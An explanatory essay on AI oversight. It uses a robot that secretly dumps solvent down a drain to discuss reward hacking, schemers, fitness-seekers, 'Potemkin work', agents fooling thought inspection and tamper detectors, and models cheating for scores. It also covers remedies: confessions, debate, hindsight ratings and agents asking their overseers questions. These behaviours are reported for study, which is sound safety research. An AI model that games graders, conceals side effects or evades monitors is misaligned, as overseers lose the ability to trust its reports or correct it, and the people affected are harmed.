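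Byrnes is exploring an alternative in which the reward also depends on the agent's thoughts. But a reader pointed out that his argument seems to apply to any imperfect inspection of thoughts. If overseers reward the robot for internal activity that looks sincere, it can get away with dumping the solvent by producing that activity. Byrnes partly agreed, saying that his pessimism extends to some rewards of this kind. Inspection could still help, because the robot would have to disguise its plan as well as hide the solvent, but the inspection would have to be good enough that the robot couldn't learn to fool it.

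*Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) found that in models that already have certain traits, reinforcement learning can strengthen a tendency to comply only under oversight.

### What if honest habits come first?

Alex Turner, who developed attainable utility preservation, argues that a trained agent generally doesn't come to want reward. In training, reward strengthens whatever thinking led to the rewarded action. If someone presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin, the robot is probably thinking about rubbish when it is rewarded, so it gets better at noticing and collecting rubbish. It may later work out what the button does, but training has never rewarded it for thinking about buttons, so it has no obvious reason to press this one.

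A common counterargument is that training selects agents for high reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for the spread of genes without producing minds that care mainly about spreading genes. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that reliably goes with it. If the goal in a maze is always the only red object, an agent that wants red objects scores as well as one that wants reward.

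Byrnes, who is more pessimistic about where training leads, supports part of this view with a human example. Many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug, even though they would find it very rewarding, because they don't want to become addicts. They avoid an experience that would change their values because of the values they already have.

Turner helped edit a story that applies this idea to approval, and accepted it as plausible. An agent receives a reward of 1 if a human approves of what it did and 0 otherwise. Early in training, it earns approval by being honest and considerate, so it becomes motivated to act that way. Later, it becomes clever enough to realise that tricking the human would also earn approval. But it also sees that being rewarded for one trick would make it more inclined to try others, so it avoids them. Random experiments are unlikely to lead it into an elaborate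 deception, and its existing dislike of deception shapes its deliberate experiments.

The story's author doubted it because training in a complicated world also rewards trying new things in case they turn out well, and this habit could lead the agent to manipulate people. Turner thought the habit might become more selective, and noted that he is curious about maths and art but not about a life of crime.

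The crux is what happens when the agent first tries a concealed shortcut and earns a high rating. Suppose a policy-gradient method trains the workshop robot, comparing each rating with its usual 7 and using a step size of 0.1. The drain earns 9, so each use multiplies the odds of using it again by about e^(0.1 × 2), or 1.22. If *p* is the probability that the robot uses the drain, the average change per job in the logarithm of those odds is

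0.1 × (9 − 7) × p(1 − p)

This is very small when p is small, because the robot hardly ever gets the higher rating.

| How often the robot uses the drain at first | Approximate number of jobs before it uses the drain half the time |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 540 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Never | It never does |

A single rewarded accident therefore makes little difference, and honest habits could outlast a short period of training. They are much less likely to last if training is long and the robot keeps experimenting.

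On Turner's account, the effect of the reward also depends on what the robot was thinking when it used the drain. If it just took a wrong turn, the reward strengthens a tendency to go that way. If it reasoned that nobody looks under the drain cover, the reward strengthens a habit of looking for places nobody checks, which would also help it find bins and patches of open ground. In that case, Turner's account leads towards Byrnes's conclusion.

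The agent in the story protects itself by avoiding tricks, so it has to recognise them. A robot that mistakenly believes the drain leads to a treatment tank will use it, get a 9 and become more likely to use it again, without having decided to deceive anyone. An agent that avoids experiences that might change its values could also preserve bad values, which would make it harder to correct.

Turner's argument originally assumed that agents don't think about reward early in training. He has since acknowledged that language models can think about reward from the start, because they learn from human writing before reinforcement learning begins, and that RLHF may well reinforce these thoughts. *Demand characteristics* describes the same mechanism. A model that has read about graders can reason about what a grader is looking for, and training can amplify this reasoning when it raises the score.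 *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports an example in which a model increasingly favoured hints about reward over direct instructions.

### Agents that want to be selected

*Fitness-Seekers* (2026), by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, considers a broader set of motives than wanting reward. A pattern of thinking is "fit" if it goes on to influence the AI system that developers actually use. A fitness-seeker wants that influence, or something that leads almost directly to it, such as a high reward for its current task. Another kind wants everything to look good to the developers, so that they never notice anything they would want to fix. This motive is very close to wanting actual approval.

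A schemer also behaves well in training, but it does so to further a long-term goal. It therefore needs the extra reasoning that cooperating now will serve that goal later. Redwood Research argues that this reasoning may disappear if it never changes what the agent does during training, leaving an agent that seeks high ratings for their own sake. This is a reason to expect fitness-seekers rather than schemers, but not to expect either of them rather than an agent with good motives.

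A schemer and a rating-seeker would behave differently once deployed. A schemer may be willing to wait years, and its copies can work together because they share a goal. A typical rating-seeker cares about the rating for its current task, not the ratings its copies receive. Developers can also satisfy it easily by giving it the rating it wants.

One proposed test is to honestly offer an agent control of its own reward in an isolated system. The table shows what some idealised agents would do if they believed the offer, and what they might do if they were monitoring a copy of themselves.

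| What the agent wants | Offered control of its own reward | Sees a copy of itself using the drain |
|---|---|---|
| A high rating for this task | Accepts, even though this reveals its motive | Probably reports it, if reporting earns a good rating |
| To remain in use | Declines, so that developers keep it | May stay silent, in case developers withdraw both |
| A long-term goal | Declines and waits | Stays silent if this helps the goal |

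An agent that accepts the offer gives developers a useful warning, but they may then train it until it declines. That could produce an agent that has learned to distrust such offers, or one that wants above all to remain in use. Uesato and colleagues saw something similar on a small scale when an agent trained against a tampering detector learned to tamper without triggering it.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) identifies the main near-term danger as "Potemkin work", which looks good wherever somebody might check it and may be poor everywhere else. A robot that wants only a high rating has no reason to protect a well that nobody tests, so it could poison the well without any long-term plan. Redwood Research also warns that these motives may not last. If one copy of an AI adopts an ambitious goal while in use, it might pass that goal on to other copies through shared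 memory.

Turner's point about evolution is also an objection here, because an agent can be good at getting selected without wanting to be selected. Redwood Research accepts that a collection of narrower habits could earn equally high scores, and says fitness-seekers are far from certain to arise. In November 2026, it reported that recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, appear to cheat because cheating raises their score. That makes score-seeking more plausible, but we can't tell an agent's ultimate aim from good scores alone. OpenAI notes that an agent might value a grader's approval for its own sake, or might seek it to protect some other objective, for example by avoiding modification.

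### Taking pride in what nobody sees

Byrnes has also looked for a kind of reward that could make an agent behave well when no one is watching, and his main example is human pride. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes (2025) proposes that the human brain has an innate "Approval Reward" that makes you feel good when a friend or someone you admire is pleased with you, and bad when they are displeased. Imagining their reaction has a similar but weaker effect, and he wouldn't be surprised if some people imagine such reactions 10,000 times a day.

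This gives people some motivation to follow rules even when they are confident nobody will find out. Byrnes compares it to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, where you may feel anxious even though you know the spider can't get out. He expects the effect to be small in some cases, and other motives can outweigh it.

*"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* explains how this could prevent deception. Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could win Hugh's praise by tricking him into thinking that Alex is honest. But Alex also imagines what Hugh would think of the plan. Because Alex knows it is a trick, the imagined Hugh knows too, and he is appalled. Alex feels this disapproval while still considering the plan, which makes the trick less attractive. This is a human version of Demski's proposal to judge plans with the present overseer.

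The imagined judge also nearly meets Christiano's standard for an informed overseer, who knows everything the agent knows and nothing more. If a robot knows that the drain leaks, it imagines an overseer who knows it too, even if the real overseer doesn't.

Ordinary training on approval wouldn't necessarily produce this judge. *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (Byrnes, 2025) considers a person who secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to develop a "desire to be noticed following the rules", rather than pride in following them. Approval Reward is different because just thinking about an action can trigger it.

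It is less obvious why people don't gradually learn that secret wrongdoing does them no harm. Byrnes suggests that the brain updates its model of other people's feelings mainly when those people are physically present, but still applies the model to people who are far away. He imagines being offered a bubble tea for his spouse in exchange for destroying a planet of happy aliens whom nobody on Earth could ever observe. He would refuse, and he thinks this is partly because the thought of the suffering aliens would itself be unpleasant.

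A commenter objected that no feedback corrects the imagined judge if its approval diverges from what is actually good. Byrnes replied that he was studying something human brains can do, not offering a plan for aligning AI. The pause in learning makes the objection more serious because, while it keeps rewarded secrets from weakening the judge, it could also preserve the judge's mistakes. If the robot's imagined judge thinks solvent is harmless once it is underground, the robot could take pride in using hidden drains for years.

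The agent could also imagine the wrong judge. Byrnes notes that 13-year-olds tend to copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds, and another commenter asked what would happen if an AI system sought approval from its own copies instead of from humans. Even if the agent imagined the right judge, it would still want approval from real people. Byrnes thinks the same drive leads humans to sugar-coat bad news, avoid blame and flatter those they consider important.

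Language models already show some behaviour typical of Approval Reward, which Byrnes attributes to their imitation of humans. Researchers disagree about whether this behaviour would survive in more capable systems. Byrnes expects agents built mainly through reinforcement learning to lack Approval Reward unless programmers deliberately add it, which nobody yet knows how to do, and he has "strong concerns" that it wouldn't work in such systems.

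An imagined judge can react only to side effects that the agent itself thinks of. If the robot considers the pipe and thinks a leak is likely enough, it chooses the drum, for which it imagines a 7. If it never thinks of a leak, it imagines a 9 for the drain and feels good about using it.

The robot therefore gains 2 points of imagined approval by not thinking about the pipe. Byrnes observes that people avoid the sting of disapproval by ignoring the person who disapproves, or by deciding that this person is unimportant or an enemy. A robot with a similar reward could learn to avoid thoughts about where drains lead. To prevent this, its designers would have to reward it for looking for side effects, including those its imagined overseer would disapprove of.

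## Does giving the human more information close the gap?

Nobody yet knows how to build the imagined judge Byrnes describes, so developers still depend on a real overseer, who sees only a clean floor. They could at least give that overseer more information by collecting the rating later, having the agent report on itself, having a second AI system criticise the agent's work, or letting the agent ask questions.

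### Rating after the consequences

The workshop overseer rates each job long before any solvent can reach the well. *RLHS* tests collecting ratings after the consequences, using chatbots that advise customers on what to buy. The chatbot sees every product's features, but the customer has to ask about them. Under ordinary RLHF, the customer rates the chatbot when the conversation ends. That rating depends partly on what the customer expects, such as whether the television they chose will have 8K resolution, so the chatbot can raise the rating by making the customer too optimistic.

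With hindsight simulation, a language model simulates what happens next. The customer buys the television, learns whether it meets their requirement, and only then gives a rating. The simulated outcome may be wrong, but it doesn't depend on how the chatbot described the television, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

During training, a larger language model simulated the customers and the outcomes, and the smaller chatbots learned from 10,000 comparisons for each task. Then 200 people used the shopping chatbots and gave two ratings, one after deciding what to do and another after buyers had learned whether the product was suitable. True utility was −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on its price.

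| Feedback used in training | First rating (out of 5) | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first rating would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots.

Economists call something an experience good if the buyer can learn its quality by using it, as with a television's resolution. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may never learn. For example, someone who has had their appendix out feels the same afterwards whether or not it was diseased.

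Side effects differ in the same way. The overseer will notice within weeks if solvent slowly softens the workshop floor, but may never find out if it contaminates the well, because the neighbour drinks that water. The neighbour might notice an odd taste, but nobody would notice a vapour that slightly raised everyone's risk of illness. All three tasks in *RLHS* (shopping, choosing restaurants and choosing courses) involved features that a user could check later, so the results are better evidence about side effects the overseer will eventually notice than about those the overseer may never discover.

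Waiting doesn't have to reveal the harm every time. As with spot checks of the drain, the robot uses the drum if there is more than a 10% chance that the overseer hears about the contaminated well before rating the job. But the news may take months, and the robot could do hundreds of jobs in that time. Rewarding real outcomes also brings back the problem MONA was designed to avoid, because the robot could gain by tampering with the well water test.

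Simulation removes the delay. However, if the simulator wrongly shows the drain leading to a treatment tank, the overseer will see a clean well and give a 9 every time. Someone also has to think of including the well in the simulation.

### An honest report that can't lower the score

The robot often knows where it put the solvent, so the overseer could ask it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes a way of training models to answer such questions honestly. The model gives its usual answer and then writes a separate confession about how it behaved. Training rewards the answer for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness but rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing the model admits lowers the reward for its answer.

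OpenAI keeps the two rewards separate so that confessing doesn't lower the reward for the job. Suppose an honest confession earns the workshop robot 1 point. If the overseer read the confession before rating the job, a robot that had used the drain would get −11 + 1 = −10 for admitting it and 9 for successfully denying it. With separate rewards, the robot gets 9 for the job whether or not it admits using the drain, plus 1 for an honest confession.

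A model might still try to fool whoever judges its confession. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that a model does better to be honest as long as the judge is more likely to accept a true confession than a false one. For example, if a lie works half the time, confessing is the better choice whenever the judge can verify the confession more than half the time. They expect this condition to hold often, because checking one admitted fault is easier than searching an entire answer for faults.

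One experiment tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to add "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the judge became worse at noticing such failures during training. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but their accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest* gives the main result from OpenAI's tests, which were designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in about 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, so how good it is depends on how often the model misbehaved. If it misbehaved in half of them, it confessed about 91% of the time, but if it misbehaved in a tenth, it confessed only 56% of the time.

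Keeping the rewards apart also means a robot trained this way still gets 9 for using the drain. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that confessions report misbehaviour but don't prevent it. After a confession, the overseer can clean up the solvent or block the drain. If they lower the rating because of it, the robot again has a reason not to confess.

Confessions work less well when the model is confused than when it misbehaves on purpose. A robot that wrongly thinks the drain leads to a treatment tank doesn't know it has anything to confess. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) suggests that such confusion is common among software agents. Across six models, agents treated a failure as a problem in 91.3% of trials when a tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% when the tool returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where there were none.

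The confession's format also limits what it reveals, because the model lists the objectives it should have met and says whether it met them. If the robot's list contains only a clean floor and a quick finish, it can report honestly on both without mentioning the drain. Barak and colleagues warn that a model may answer honestly but say nothing about "questions we did not know to ask".

Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, tested whether a form could produce such admissions without special training. GPT-5.6 Sol read 100 artificial logs in which an agent had requested data that never arrived. For each log, Rocchia asked the model to answer a question that depended on the missing data and to add a record with a section for anything unresolved. The model mentioned the missing data in 29 of the records and wrote in the other 71 that nothing was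 unresolved. A second run gave 30 and 70.

In the second run, whenever the answer didn't mention that data was missing, the record didn't either. Yet when Rocchia asked the model directly whether any request had left data missing, it answered yes for every log. The model could recognise the problem but usually didn't report it unprompted. This shows that a general invitation to list problems can work much less well than a specific question. It isn't evidence against OpenAI's method, because the model hadn't been trained to confess. When a model claims that nothing is unresolved, Rocchia recommends checking the claim against the log. In the workshop, the overseer could check it against the weight of the drum.

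In *Split Personality Training*, developers switch on the second persona, which does the reporting, only after the model has finished its work. Training this persona to be candid therefore can't change how the model does its work, whereas confession training adjusts the same model that does the task. The researchers tested the method on a model that others had trained to exploit invented biases and to deny doing so. *Split Personality Training* reports that the persona in the best version flagged 96.6% of the responses that exploited a bias and cleared 95.3% of those that didn't. A similar model that could read only the responses caught 46.1%, so access to the first model's internal activity seems to have helped. But the researchers knew which biases to look for when they scored the test, and nobody knows in advance which side effects to look for when a robot's side effects are unknown.

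### Can critics help people judge what they can't check?

A second AI system could look for problems that the first one didn't mention. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human decides which one is right. If this works, a person who can't judge the answer on their own may be able to judge the arguments.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence on whether debate helps people. The researchers collected 507 judgements about scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, from people without expertise in them. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Some participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. For comparison, others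 questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, whether or not it was true.

| Source of help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, with several people's votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate were statistically significant, but the change with one adviser was not. Part of the difference may come from the debate group's lower starting point, and 57.6% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing. Confident judgements were more accurate. When people were at least 85% confident, 75% of their judgements were correct, but only about a quarter of all judgements met that threshold.

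An earlier experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19. Debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3.

Other ways of showing people AI arguments have worked less well. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, found no overall advantage for either of the two simple methods they tried. After doing research online, participants became more confident in the AI system's answers even when those answers were wrong. The full paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), adds that people with AI help did worse on difficult factual questions than the AI system alone. But seeing arguments for both answers seemed to help in the rare cases where the system was wrong, which matter most to an overseer.

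People can also become more accurate without getting better at catching errors. In *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, help from an AI system raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3% on questions where the system had low confidence. Most of the gain came from people accepting its correct suggestions. An overseer who improves this way would still accept a confident report that the drain is safe.

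Debate can also change what a model learns. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker AI model as judge. If 6 of the judge's 8 votes favoured the solver, the solver got a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The judge stayed reliable for much longer when there was a critic, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

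In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms, which swayed the judge, and it won on almost every problem. The researchers stopped this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, though this sometimes leaves too little room to explain a fault. In the workshop, a critic that wins by casting doubt on everything would do more harm than good because, as before, the robot goes back to the drain if the overseer comes to doubt slow jobs as much as quick ones.

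*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. A critic with the pipe plans could meet the first condition by pointing out a crack. A copy of the robot with the same wrong map couldn't, and both sides would take the treatment tank for granted. Carro and colleagues also found that, as judges, GPT-5.2 became more accurate with debate but the small model Gemma-3-4B became much less accurate, so a developer can't assume that an AI judge will benefit as people did.

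### When should the agent ask?

An agent could ask the overseer about possible side effects before it causes them. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, designed a robot that decides which situations to ask about and how to ask. It might ask the human to approve an action, correct one, compare two, or demonstrate a safe one. The robot starts by assuming that nothing it does has side effects. It then repeats these steps until it has used up its budget for questions:

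1. It groups similar situations together and asks more often about groups where earlier answers showed that it was wrong.
2. It chooses a type of question by weighing how much it could learn, how much effort an answer takes, and how likely the human is to answer.
3. It uses the answers to predict which other actions have mild or severe side effects, and adds penalties for them.

In simulations, this avoided side effects about as well as the alternatives, or better. In a city where crossing grass caused damage, the robot's average travel cost was 49, compared with 36 for a robot that ignored side effects and 51 for one that knew all the penalties. The robot learned quickly from corrections, but somebody had to watch it constantly. Each approval took less effort, but the robot needed more of them.

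The method assumes that the human already knows which actions are harmful and always answers accurately. If the robot asked whether it could pour solvent down the drain, the overseer would say yes, and the robot would record the drain as safe. Asking questions gives the robot the overseer's knowledge, but the problem in the workshop is that the overseer lacks information the robot has.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, July 2026) models a case where a human and an AI each know something the other doesn't. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf. Only the robot can tell whether the shelf is sound, and only the human operator knows how much speed and safety matter to them. The robot can go ahead or ask first. If it asks, the operator can trust it or step in, but if it goes ahead, the operator can't stop it.

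In Tong's example, grabbing the item is worth 430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged. The robot knows that the shelf is damaged, but the operator thinks there is a 30% chance of damage, so the operator's expected value is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. An operator who doesn't treat the robot's question as a warning will therefore let it go ahead. Asking lowers the payoff by 100, so a robot that expects this response grabs the item without asking, even though it wants the same outcome as the operator.

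This failure occurs whenever the operator thinks damage is less than about 34% likely and the robot thinks the operator is more than about 12% likely to object to it. If both know that the robot asks only when it has found damage, the operator knows to stop whenever it asks. Tong proves that the best joint policy then does not depend on how likely the operator thought damage was.

The same thing can happen with the drain. An overseer who thinks a leak is 5% likely rates the drain 1 point above the drum and lets the robot use it, although a real leak makes the drain 18 points worse. If asking lowers the score by 1 point and the overseer takes the question as a warning, each question about a real leak saves a net 17 points.

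Tong also considers how an operator who ignores the warning might learn over time, for example by seeing the results of each job. The operator needs at least L/η jobs on average, where L measures how far their belief has to move and η measures how much information each job gives them on average. Raising their suspicion of a leak from 5% to 10% gives an L of about 0.75, so if η were 0.01, they would need at least 75 jobs on average. But the floor looks equally clean whether or not the pipe leaks, so η is zero and the operator never learns this way.

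The other way is for the robot to keep asking even though the operator ignores the first question. In Tong's model, the operator takes in the warning by the next round and then starts to step in. This is worthwhile if the robot is confident enough that the operator would object and if later rounds matter enough. It could work for the drain, because the overseer learns from the question and doesn't need to see the well.

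### What makes a question worth asking

Tong's robot shares the operator's goals, but a robot that pursues only actual approval has less reason to ask. This second robot gets 9 points for using the drain without asking. If it asks and the overseer tells it to use the drum, it gets 6 points, which is 7 for the drum minus 1 for the interruption. The overseer could add 4 points for every question, but then the robot would ask before every job, and the overseer could no longer treat a question as a warning.

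Instead, the overseer could inspect the pipe whenever the robot asks, and give the extra 4 points only if there is a leak. A robot that is sure there is a leak then gets 7 − 1 + 4 = 10 for asking and 9 for staying silent. If it is sure the pipe is sound, it gets 8 for asking and 9 for staying silent. The overseer has to inspect only when the robot asks, but should also make sure the robot isn't causing leaks to earn the extra points.

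This works well only if the robot can recognise a leak. Suppose 5 pipes in 100 leak, and the robot makes errors at the rates that *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* found for plausible wrong values and non-existent problems. It would ask about roughly 3 of the 5 leaking pipes and 25 of the 95 sound ones. The overseer would inspect 28 pipes to find 3 leaks, and would miss the other 2. If the overseer didn't inspect, a question about a pipe would raise their estimate of the chance that it leaks from 5% to only about 10%, which is barely enough to make the drum the better choice. Overseers who get that many false alarms may also stop paying attention to them.

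*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that, in a conversation, an AI system's answers can steer the human's next question. It also cites experiments in which many human judges made errors because a single adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. If the robot reports that the floor has no residue, the overseer may ask how it removed the residue and never ask where the solvent went. The robot would then have chosen what the overseer learned, even if everything it said was true.

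Overseers can limit this by choosing some questions before the job starts and asking them every time, whatever the robot reports. The neighbour could help write them, since people who might be harmed will think of things that the overseer wouldn't. For example, the overseer could quickly ask, "Where is the solvent now?" A robot trained to answer honestly would say that it had poured the solvent down the drain. If its map were wrong, it might add that the solvent was now in the treatment tank, but somebody could then check the pipe.
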